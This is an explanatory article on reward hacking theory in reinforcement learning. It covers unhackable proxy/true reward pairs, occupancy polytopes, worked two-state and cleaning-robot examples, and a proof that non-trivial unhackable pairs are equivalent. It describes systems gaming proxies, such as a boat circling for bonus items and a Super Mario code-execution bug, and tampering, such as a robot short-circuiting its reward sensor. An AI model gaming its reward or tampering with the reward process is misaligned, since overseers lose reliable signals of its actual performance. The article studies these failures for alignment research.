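# Unhackable reward pairs and the partial identifiability of reward functions

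## Rewards, policies and expected return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring a larger total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. People can rarely write down a reward function that captures all they want, so they usually optimise a substitute, called the proxy reward. This may be a hand-written formula or a function fitted to human demonstrations or judgements. The true reward is the function that does capture what they want. The proxy and true rewards form an unhackable pair when no change in behaviour can raise the proxy total and lower the true one. A related difficulty, partial identifiability, arises when several reward functions fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data.

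In practice, a higher proxy score may come with a worse result. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of exams. Marks normally go together with knowledge, but students with a strong enough incentive to score well may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

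In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, then turn to the easier question of when optimising it could make behaviour worse. They cite experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Nine hand-made cases are too few to give a general rate, but they show that the problem extends beyond the boat example. By "optimising", Skalse and colleagues mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy scores. The search may stop well short of the best possible score, and nobody can predict which behaviours it will pass through on the way, so the whole ranking of behaviours under each reward matters, not just which one ranks highest.

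### The environment

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function. The environment is all of these except the reward function. All the results below assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

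A state describes the situation at one moment. In the textbook problem of balancing a pole on a cart, the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. These values are rounded if the set of states must be finite. The reward is 1 whenever the pole is still up. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

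In its most general form the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on where the action leads. For expected totals in a fixed environment only its average over next states counts, so a function of state and action is enough:

R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′), summed over s′.

The discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, for example, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Discounting keeps the total reward of an endless run finite, and a low γ gives distant rewards little weight.

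### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. If the probabilities depend only on the current state, the policy is stationary, also called "memoryless". A non-stationary policy may use everything that has happened so far. From here on, policies are stationary unless stated otherwise. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one action in each state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which is more than a million for ten states and four actions. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, which randomise in at least one state.

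A policy and an environment together generate a random sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return from the starting distribution. The policy ordering under a reward function ranks all policies by value, with ties allowed. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

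### Value as reward times visits

Nearly everything that follows depends on one fact about J. RL Theory's lecture notes *2. The Fundamental Theorem* give the short derivation line by line.

At each time t exactly one state-action pair occurs. The reward at time t therefore equals the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of R(s, a) times an indicator, which is 1 if that pair occurs at time t and 0 if it does not. The expected value of the indicator is just the probability of the pair at that time. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

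J(π) = Σ over t of γᵗ · Σ over (s, a) of R(s, a) · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The number R(s, a) does not change with time. Adding up over time first therefore lets it move outside the inner sum, and what it multiplies is

F(s, a) = Σ over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

This is the visit count of the pair (s, a): the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. (Taking an infinite sum out of an expectation needs some care, but here rewards are bounded and the weights γᵗ shrink fast enough.) The result is

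J(π) = Σ over (s, a) of R(s, a) · F(s, a).

J is the inner product of the reward vector and the vector of visit counts, so it is linear in each. Averaging the visit counts of two policies therefore averages their values, under any reward. The policy and the environment affect J only through the visit counts, and the reward only supplies the weights on those counts. Many papers call the visit counts the discounted occupancy measure.

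### A two-state example

Skalse and colleagues use an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and γ = 0.5. There are four deterministic policies, written πij, where i is the action taken in state 0 and j is the action taken in state 1.

The policy π00 always chooses action 0. At time 0 the system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, which adds 0.5 to the visit counts of both (0, 0) and (1, 0). From time 1 onwards the system is always in state 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 to the count of (0, 0). The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1) never occur. In the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), the visit counts are therefore (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0). They add up to 2, as they do for every policy here, because 1/(1 − γ) = 2.

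Let the true reward be (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy be (0, 3, 2, 1), with the pairs in the same order as before. The proxy is one of the rewards that Skalse and colleagues examine in this environment. The two rewards differ only in the value they assign to staying in state 1.

| Policy | Behaviour | Visit counts | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | always goes to state 0 | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
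| π01 | stays where it starts | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| π10 | switches at every step | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| π11 | always goes to state 1 | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3 |

For π11, the true value is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.5, and the proxy value is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.

Linearity already limits what any reward can do here. The visit counts of π10 plus three times those of π01 come to (3, 1, 1, 3), and twice those of π00 plus twice those of π11 come to (3, 1, 1, 3) as well. So, whatever the reward,

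J(π10) + 3 J(π01) = 2 J(π00) + 2 J(π11).

The values of three of the policies determine the value of the fourth. No reward can put both π10 and π01 above the other two, since the left side of the equation would then exceed the right. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orders of the four policies.

### The shape of the set of policies

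For each state, the total visits must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits to all the pairs that lead there, each weighted by its transition probability. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this condition "flow conservation". Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the visit counts of some policy, as Karwowski and colleagues recall from Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability F(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. In a state with no visits, the policy can do anything without changing the counts.

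Linear equations and inequalities define the set of possible visit counts, so the set is convex with flat sides. It is also bounded, because the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Such a set is called a polytope, which generalizes polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. There are |S||A| visit counts, and each of the |S| flow equations removes one dimension, so the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1). A policy has the same number of free parameters, because in each state the probabilities of all actions but one determine the last.

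The corners are the deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. They start from a policy that randomises and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first one also uses. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's visit counts that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry falls to zero, and the remainder, scaled back up, satisfies the flow equations and belongs to a policy that randomises less. Repeating this finitely many times leaves only deterministic policies.

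*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that each of these policies sits at a corner of the polytope. Suppose the visit counts of a deterministic policy lay strictly between two other points of the polytope. Neither point could include visits to a state-action pair that the deterministic policy never visits, so the policies behind both points would take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they reach. All three would then have identical visit counts, which contradicts the assumption that the points were different. A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at some corner, so every reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy. Finding one is a linear programming problem.

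In the two-state example the polytope has 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 dimensions, so it can be drawn in the plane. Let x be the visit count of (0, 1), the move from state 0 to state 1, and y that of (1, 0), the move back. The flow equations give the other two counts: 1 − 2x + y for (0, 0) and 1 + x − 2y for (1, 1). In (x, y) coordinates, the four deterministic policies lie at (0, 0) for π01, (0.5, 0) for π11, (1, 1) for π10 and (0, 0.5) for π00. These points are the corners of a kite, and every stochastic policy lies on its edges or inside it.

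Non-stationary policies add no new points to the kite. Suppose a system tosses a coin to choose its first action and then repeats that action forever, which requires memory. Half the time it behaves like π00 and half the time like π11, so its visit counts are the average of theirs, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Dividing each count by the total visits to its state gives a stationary policy with the same counts. At every step, this policy stays in the current state with probability 3/4 and switches with probability 1/4. RL Theory proves that this construction works for any policy, provided the starting distribution is fixed. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) notes that textbooks have reported the equivalence for decades for countable sets of states and actions. Tossing a fresh coin at every step gives a different point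 of the kite, with a count of 0.5 for every state-action pair. Its expected return under the true reward is 3.5, compared with 2.75 for the single toss.

### A reward as a direction

Calculating J therefore takes two steps, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) describe in *STARC*. The first maps the policy to its point in the polytope and does not involve the reward. The second applies a linear function, given by the reward, to that point. The paper compares this to expected utility, where a person assigns a number to each of finitely many outcomes and ranks lotteries by their average value. The analogy is not exact, because an environment may have no policy that produces a given lottery over trajectories.

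A linear function on a flat body has a direction in which it rises fastest, and points of equal value lie at right angles to that direction. For the example, putting the expressions for the four visit counts into the inner product gives

true value = 2 + 5x − 2y

proxy value = 1 + 4x.

The constants 2 and 1 shift the values of all policies equally, so they don't affect the ranking. The four numbers in each reward can affect the ranking only through two combinations, which are 5 and −2 for the true reward and 4 and 0 for the proxy. The proxy value depends only on how often the system moves from state 0 to state 1, so policies with equal proxy value lie on vertical lines across the kite. Policies with equal true value lie on slanted lines that rise 5 units for every 2 units to the right.

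## What makes a pair of reward functions hackable

In the two-state example, the true reward ranks the four deterministic policies π00, π01, π11, π10 from worst to best. The proxy gives the same order, except that π00 and π01 tie. No switch between these four policies raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Skalse and colleagues turned this property into a definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of policies under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

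J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If Π contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that tie under one reward cannot make the pair hackable.

The terms vary between versions of the paper. The NeurIPS proceedings list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), and the ICML abstract by Skalse and colleagues uses "ungameable" instead of "unhackable". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls it "value inversion" when two policies satisfy the inequalities, and applies the same condition to one reward under two sets of transition probabilities, the real ones and those in a planner's model. A planner with a perfect reward can therefore still choose the worse of two policies, because it predicts their consequences wrongly.

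### What the definition depends on

Whether a pair is hackable depends on the set of policies, and adding policies can create inversions but never remove them. For instance, we can add a fifth policy to the two-state example that always leaves state 1 and chooses between the two actions with equal probability in state 0. Its visit counts are (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The two rewards differ only on staying in state 1, which this policy never does, so its value is 3.4 under both. Switching from π11 to this policy raises the proxy value from 3 to 3.4 and lowers the true value from 4.5 to 3.4. The pair is therefore hackable on the set of five policies, although it is unhackable on the four deterministic ones.

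Whether two reward functions are hackable also depends on the environment, including the discount factor, so it can't be determined from the functions alone. The policy π00 has value 1 under both rewards at any γ, because it earns only a reward of 2 at the first step, with probability 1/2. The policy π01 stays where it starts and earns reward only if it starts in state 1. Its value is 1/(1 − γ) under the true reward and half of that under the proxy. At γ = 0.2 these values are 1.25 and 0.625, so the true reward ranks π01 above π00 and the proxy ranks it below, which makes the pair hackable even on the deterministic policies. At γ = 0.5 the two policies have equal proxy value, and at γ = 0.9 the proxy ranks all four policies exactly as the true reward does.

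The definition covers every pair of policies in Π, because requiring agreement only on the best policy would be too weak. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy can be made optimal by a reward of 0 for the actions it might take and −1 for all others. In the two-state example, the best policy is π10, and this construction gives the reward (−1, 0, 0, −1). As a proxy, this reward has the same best policy as the true reward. But π01 has a proxy value of −2 and π00 has −1.5, while their true values are 2 and 1. Training that moves from π01 to π00 and stops there raises the proxy value but halves the true value.

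The definition also makes no assumption about the path of training. One inversion makes a pair hackable, however unlikely a real training run is to meet those two policies. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is conservative, but defend it on the grounds that training is unpredictable and improvements can be sudden and change behaviour qualitatively. They cite work by Zhang and others on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, in which the system learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. In experiments by Ibarz and others and by Pan and others, true and proxy reward first rose together, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good early results under both rewards are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Such a collapse cannot happen on any path through Π if the pair is unhackable, but hackability means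 only that it is possible.

### Trivial, equivalent and simplified rewards

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is trivial on Π if it gives every policy in Π the same value. Any pair that includes a trivial reward is unhackable, because that reward never ranks one policy strictly above another. Constant rewards are trivial on every set, but a trivial reward need not be constant. In the two-state example, the reward (1, 2, −1, 0) gives every policy the value 1. Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they order the policies in Π the same way, so equivalent rewards are also unhackable.

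A simplification is a more interesting case. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on Π if it meets three conditions:

- whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), J₂(π) = J₂(π′);
- for at least one pair of policies, J₂(π) = J₂(π′) although J₁(π) ≠ J₁(π′).

A simplification may thus turn strict preferences into ties, but it may not break ties or reverse strict preferences. On the four deterministic policies, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) is a simplification of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), so the true reward is a refinement of the proxy. A simplification is trivial if the simplified reward is trivial.

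Unhackability is symmetric, because swapping π and π′ swaps the roles of the two rewards. It is not transitive, because a constant reward is unhackable with every other reward. Transitivity would therefore make any two rewards unhackable with each other, including a reward and its negative.

Unhackability can fail to be transitive even when none of the rewards is constant. Let (0, 3, 2, 0.5) be a third reward in the two-state example. Under it, π01 has value 0.5, π00 has 1, π11 has 2.25 and π10 has 5. On the deterministic policies, this reward is unhackable with (0, 3, 2, 1), which ties π00 and π01, and (0, 3, 2, 1) is unhackable with the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). But (0, 3, 2, 0.5) and the true reward form a hackable pair, because π01 ranks below π00 under the first and above it under the second. Someone who replaces a reward with a safe proxy, and later replaces that proxy with a safe proxy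 for it, may therefore end up with a proxy that is unsafe for the original reward.

Two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with respect to each other. If one of them ranks π strictly above π′, the original reward must too, so the other simplification cannot rank π below π′. Two refinements of the same reward can be hackable, since they may break its ties in opposite ways.

### The cleaning robot

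Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy specifies which rooms the robot cleans, so there are eight policies. A reward assigns a non-negative number to each room, in that order, and the value of a policy is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. The table gives these values for five rewards.

| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
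|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

One way to make a reward simpler is to leave something out. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0), which omits the kitchen. A switch that raises the proxy value gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom together and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true value cannot fall and the pair is unhackable. The proxy is still not a simplification in the formal sense, because the attic alone and the kitchen alone are equally good under the true reward but worth 1 and 0 under the proxy.

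With the proxy (1, 0, 0), the pair becomes hackable because the proxy and the true reward rank two options in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 0, but their true values are 1 and 2.

A proxy can also ignore differences of degree. Let the true reward be (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy (1, 1, 1), which just counts rooms. The best single room is worth 2, the worst two rooms are worth 2.5, and all three are worth more than any two. More rooms therefore always means more true value, so the pair is unhackable. The proxy is a simplification because the eight possible sets of rooms all have different true values, and the proxy only makes some of them equal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. It ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, but together they have a true value of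 2.5 and the kitchen has 3. The pair becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues draw the informal rule from these cases that the omitted details, taken together, must matter less than any detail the proxy keeps. This rule is a useful first check but is not sufficient. Suppose the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (3, 2, 1.5) and the proxy is (3, 2, 0). The omitted kitchen is worth less than either other room, yet the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together (3 to 2), while the true reward ranks it below them (3 to 3.5).

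When a proxy drops some rooms and keeps the other weights, the pair is unhackable exactly when the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the smallest non-zero difference between two proxy values, which can be smaller than any single weight. If they are worth more, adding all the omitted rooms to the lower-proxy policy of two separated by that difference reverses their true order. Otherwise, no switch that raises the proxy value can lose more in omitted rooms than it gains in the others. In the last example, the smallest difference is 1 and the kitchen is worth 1.5, so the pair is hackable. With the true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 1, 0), both numbers are 1, so the pair is unhackable, but a true value of 1.1 for the kitchen would make it hackable.

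This shortcut no longer works when a proxy changes several weights at once. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing all sets of rooms gives the right answer for any number of rooms, and they warn that no obvious simple rule can replace it. With just ten rooms, there are 1,024 policies and more than half a million pairs of policies to compare.

The additive form of the reward also limits which distinctions a designer can drop. Suppose the owner does not mind whether the robot cleans the attic, provided that it cleans the other two rooms. Cleaning all three rooms and cleaning all but the attic have equal value only if the attic is worth 0. But then cleaning the attic adds no value in any other case either, so the eight policies form four pairs that differ only in the attic, and the two policies in each pair have equal value.

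All these verdicts assume that the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 1/2 and otherwise cleans nothing, its expected value is 0.5 under both the true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0). Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. Switching from the kitchen to the random policy therefore raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so the pair is hackable once randomisation is allowed.

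### The objection to symmetry

The definition of hackability treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, even though training directly optimises only the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry counter-intuitive, but say that a one-way definition would classify every pair identically. Under the one-way definition, a pair is hackable only if the true value falls somewhere along a sequence of policies with rising proxy value. Every inversion supplies such a sequence, which goes from the policy with the lower proxy value to the one with the higher. Conversely, if the true value falls along a sequence with rising proxy value, it falls between two neighbouring policies, and those two form an inversion.

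"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" also considers restricting the definition to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. This breaks the symmetry between the proxy and the true reward, but the theorem that rules out interesting unhackable pairs over all policies still holds. Requiring the proxy to be a simplification of the true reward would also break the symmetry, but that is a more demanding condition.

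A hackable pair may still be harmless in practice. An inversion does harm only if training reaches the policy with the higher true value first and then moves to the other. Skalse and colleagues say the main problem with the strictness of their definition is its symmetry, meaning that it counts an inversion whichever policy training reaches first. In their example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a low proxy value for doing so does no harm in practice, although it makes the pair hackable. A simple behaviour with low proxy value and high true value is more worrying, because it could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. They suggest that later work weigh inversions by the probability that training meets them, which would require the assumptions about training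 that they chose to avoid. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find the definition too restrictive, and in *Correlated Proxies* they judge a proxy relative to a fixed base policy instead.

### Corrupted rewards and reward tampering

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a pair of rewards. It adds to the Markov decision process a corruption function that takes the state and the true reward and returns the reward that the system observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function then returns the maximum in that state, whatever the true reward is. Skalse and colleagues regard these true and observed rewards as exactly analogous to their true and proxy rewards.

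The two papers study different problems, however. Hackability compares two given reward functions, whereas Everitt and his co-authors consider a system that sees only the observed reward and must do well under the true one. Without limits on the corruption, the system cannot tell from its observations which policies are good. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing each reward r by 1 − r and adjusting the corruption function to match leaves every observation unchanged, but a policy that does well under the original rewards does badly under the new ones. Everitt and his co-authors prove that the worst-case loss of any policy, relative to the best one, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

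Reward tampering is a narrower term. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, such as the program that computes it or the program's inputs. For instance, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets particular sequences of moves run arbitrary code, which a capable system might use to set its own score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts tampering with "reward gaming", in which a system exploits a mistake in the reward function without interfering with its computation, as the boat that circles for bonus items does.

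Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction somewhat imprecise and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. If the state records the condition of the sensor and the program, a reward function can in principle penalise any interference with them. Tampering is then another behaviour with a high proxy value and a low true value. This works only if two situations that differ only in whether someone has altered the sensor count as different states. Otherwise, no reward function can assign them different rewards.

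## Why unhackable pairs almost never exist over all policies

In the two-state example, adding one randomised policy made the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) and the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or at least one of them is trivial.

They introduce the result with a system that can move left, move right or stay still along a line. The true reward is a bell curve over the positions, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a coarse version of it. Suppose that three of the positions, A, B and C, have true rewards 0, 0.4 and 1 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 1. As long as the system goes to one definite position, the proxy never reverses a true preference. But suppose it starts at B and goes to A or C with equal probability. If only the final position counts,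 this averages 0.5 under both rewards, while staying at B gives 0.4 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. The gamble is therefore better than staying under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

Without averages of this kind, safe simplifications are easy to find. Skalse's summary post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, compares the functions tanh, which rises everywhere, and ReLU, which is 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. They never rank two numbers in opposite orders, although ReLU ignores all differences between negative numbers. Policies are different because their visit counts can be averaged and their values are linear in those counts.

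### A proof by mixing two policies

The shorter of the two proofs covers non-stationary policies. Let R₁ and R₂ be unhackable, with neither of them trivial.

Some policy π* is then best under both rewards, namely one with the highest J₂ among the policies with the highest J₁. Any policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁ than π*, and the two would form an inversion. The same reasoning gives a policy π⊥ that is worst under both rewards.

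For any λ between 0 and 1, let π_λ be the policy that tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and then follows π* forever with probability λ and π⊥ forever with probability 1 − λ. Its value under either reward is

J(π_λ) = λ J(π*) + (1 − λ) J(π⊥).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, this value rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest. So for any policy π, exactly one mixture has the same value as π under R₁, and exactly one has the same value as π under R₂. Let α be λ for the first mixture and β be λ for the second.

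If α is greater than β, the mixture with δ = (α + β)/2 has a lower J₁ than π, because δ is less than α, and a higher J₂, because δ is greater than β. So π and this mixture form an inversion, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. If α is less than β, the same mixture gives an inversion in the other direction. Therefore α = β for every policy, and the rewards are equivalent because both rank policies by this number.

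In the two-state example, π10 is best under both rewards, with value 5, and π00 is worst under both, with value 1, though it ties with π01 under the proxy. The mixture π_λ therefore has value 1 + 4λ under both rewards. The policy π01 has true value 2 and proxy value 1, so α = 1/4 and β = 0. The mixture with λ midway between these, at δ = 1/8, has value 1.5 under both rewards. Switching from π01 to this mixture raises the proxy value from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5.

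### From mixtures to stationary policies

Because the actions of π_λ depend on its earlier toss, it is usually not stationary, and averaging the action probabilities of π* and π⊥ does not reproduce it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction once and sticking to it, so after 100 steps the agent is 100 steps from where it started. Averaging the action probabilities means choosing left or right again at every step, which typically leaves the agent only about ten steps away.

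If the set contains all stationary policies, the mixing proof is easy to repair. For every non-stationary policy, some stationary policy has the same visit counts, a result that *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits to Borkar for discounted problems. Replacing π_λ with that stationary policy leaves every value unchanged, so every inversion remains.

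For the mixtures of π10 and π00, this stationary policy always moves from state 1 to state 0, and moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 2λ/(3 − λ), which is 2/29 when λ = 1/10.

| Policy | Visit counts | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π01, stays where it starts | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| always returns from state 1, crosses from state 0 with probability 2/29 | (1.35, 0.1, 0.55, 0) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

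The two rewards differ only for staying in state 1, which the second policy never does, so its value under both is 0.1 × 3 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.4. Its proxy value is higher than π01's and its true value is lower, so the pair is hackable over stationary policies.

Any crossing probability strictly between 0 and 2/11, not just 2/29, gives an inversion with π01, and the smallest ones are the most harmful. Switching from π01 to a policy with a crossing probability of 0.01 raises the proxy value by 0.06 and lowers the true value by 0.94, almost half of π01's true value.

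The pair is hackable because the proxy gives π00 and π01 the same value, although π01's true value is higher by 1. Mixing a little of π10 into π00 raises its proxy value above π01's, and if the amount is small enough, its true value stays below π01's. The same argument works for any non-trivial proxy that ties two policies with different true values. If they tie for the highest proxy value, we can instead mix a little of a lower-proxy policy into the truly better one, which lowers its proxy value below the other's while its true value stays higher. So a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable over all policies must assign different values to any two policies whose true values differ, however unimportant the difference.

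### Theorem 1

The mixing proof uses the best policy, the worst policy and all the policies between them. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result that requires only a small region of policies, anywhere in the set of all policies.

The patch must be open. A set of stationary policies is open if one can slightly raise or lower the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any combination that still adds up to 1 in each state, without leaving the set. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, because a probability of 0 could not go down. In the two-state example, a policy is a point (p, q) in a square, where p is the probability of leaving state 0 and q is the probability of leaving state 1. Any disc inside the square, without its edge, is an open set.

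By Theorem 1, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. This holds in any environment, whatever its transition probabilities, and for an open set of any size. Since a simplification is unhackable but not equivalent to the original reward, non-trivial simplifications are also impossible on such a set.

Values are linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities, so the proof has to move from the space of policies to the polytope of visit counts. A lemma guarantees that an open set of policies corresponds to an open region of the polytope, with no gaps or folds. It rests on three facts:

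- Different policies in an open set have different visit counts. They take every action with positive probability and so reach every state, and dividing the counts by the total visits to each state recovers the action probabilities.
- Small changes in the action probabilities cause only small changes in the visit counts.
- The space of policies and the polytope both have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

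A theorem of topology called invariance of domain then gives the result. The equal dimensions are essential, since a curve drawn in a plane can satisfy the first two conditions without filling any area. In the two-state example, one can write the correspondence down. The policy (p, q) lies in the kite at

x = p(1 + 2q)/(1 + p + q), y = q(1 + 2p)/(1 + p + q),

and the way back is p = x/(1 − x + y) and q = y/(1 + x − y).

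In the main proof, Skalse and colleagues show that any two policies in the set that tie under R₁ must also tie under R₂. The two policies may lie far outside the open region, so they first make scaled-down copies of them inside it. They choose a point c in the region and move the same small fraction of the way from c towards each policy's visit counts. Because J₁ is linear, the difference in value between the copies is that fraction of the original difference. The originals tie under R₁, so the copies do too.

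The points with the same J₁ as the first copy form a flat slice through the polytope, which is a line in the kite and a hyperplane in general. The points with the same J₂ as the first copy form another flat slice. If the two slices differ, they divide the area around the copy into four wedges. Both values are higher than at the copy in one wedge, and both are lower in the opposite wedge. In each of the other two wedges, one value is higher and the other is lower. The region is open, so it includes points from these two wedges, and by the lemma each of those points belongs to a policy in the set. Any such policy would form an inversion with the policy at the first copy, so for an unhackable pair the two slices must be the same.

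The second copy lies on the J₁ slice and so also on the J₂ slice. The copies therefore tie under R₂, and by linearity the original policies do too. Swapping the two rewards gives the converse, so R₁ and R₂ have exactly the same ties. If R₁ ranks one policy strictly above another, R₂ therefore cannot tie them, and it cannot reverse them because the reward pair is unhackable, so the two rewards are equivalent.

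With equal scales on both axes, the kite's lines of equal proxy value cross its lines of equal true value at about 22°, so about 12% of the directions from an interior point raise one value and lower the other. The policies with a higher proxy value and a lower true value than π01, which sits at a corner, fill a triangle covering one eighth of the kite.

A more accurate proxy narrows the wedges, but they disappear only when the lines are exactly parallel. For example, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1.999) is still hackable with the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). A policy's values under these two rewards differ by 0.001 times its visits to (1, 1), which never exceed 1.5. An inversion can therefore lose at most 0.0015 in true value. Theorem 1 proves that inversions exist but does not bound their size.

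Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial, as Skalse's post correctly states. The paper's abstract overstates the theorem by claiming that they "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". A reward and twice that reward are unhackable because they rank all policies identically, and neither has to be constant. A trivial reward doesn't have to be constant either, as (1, 2, −1, 0) showed in the two-state example.

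### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 applies to the set of all stationary policies because that set contains an open set, the policies that take every action with positive probability. Competent training never ends with most of these policies, so the result may seem irrelevant in practice. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller sets. One contains the policies whose value is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. The other contains the policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, for some δ < 1. The second set suits a system that has nearly settled on one action per state but still explores a little.

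Neither restriction helps, because both sets contain open sets. Adding a little noise to a deterministic policy makes it occasionally pick an action at random. If the noise is small enough, the favoured action in each state still has a probability strictly above δ, and the same is true of every policy close enough to this one. For near-optimal policies, adding little enough noise to an optimal policy lowers its value by less than ε. Values change continuously with the action probabilities, so all sufficiently similar policies are also within ε of the best. By Theorem 1, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on either set are equivalent on it.

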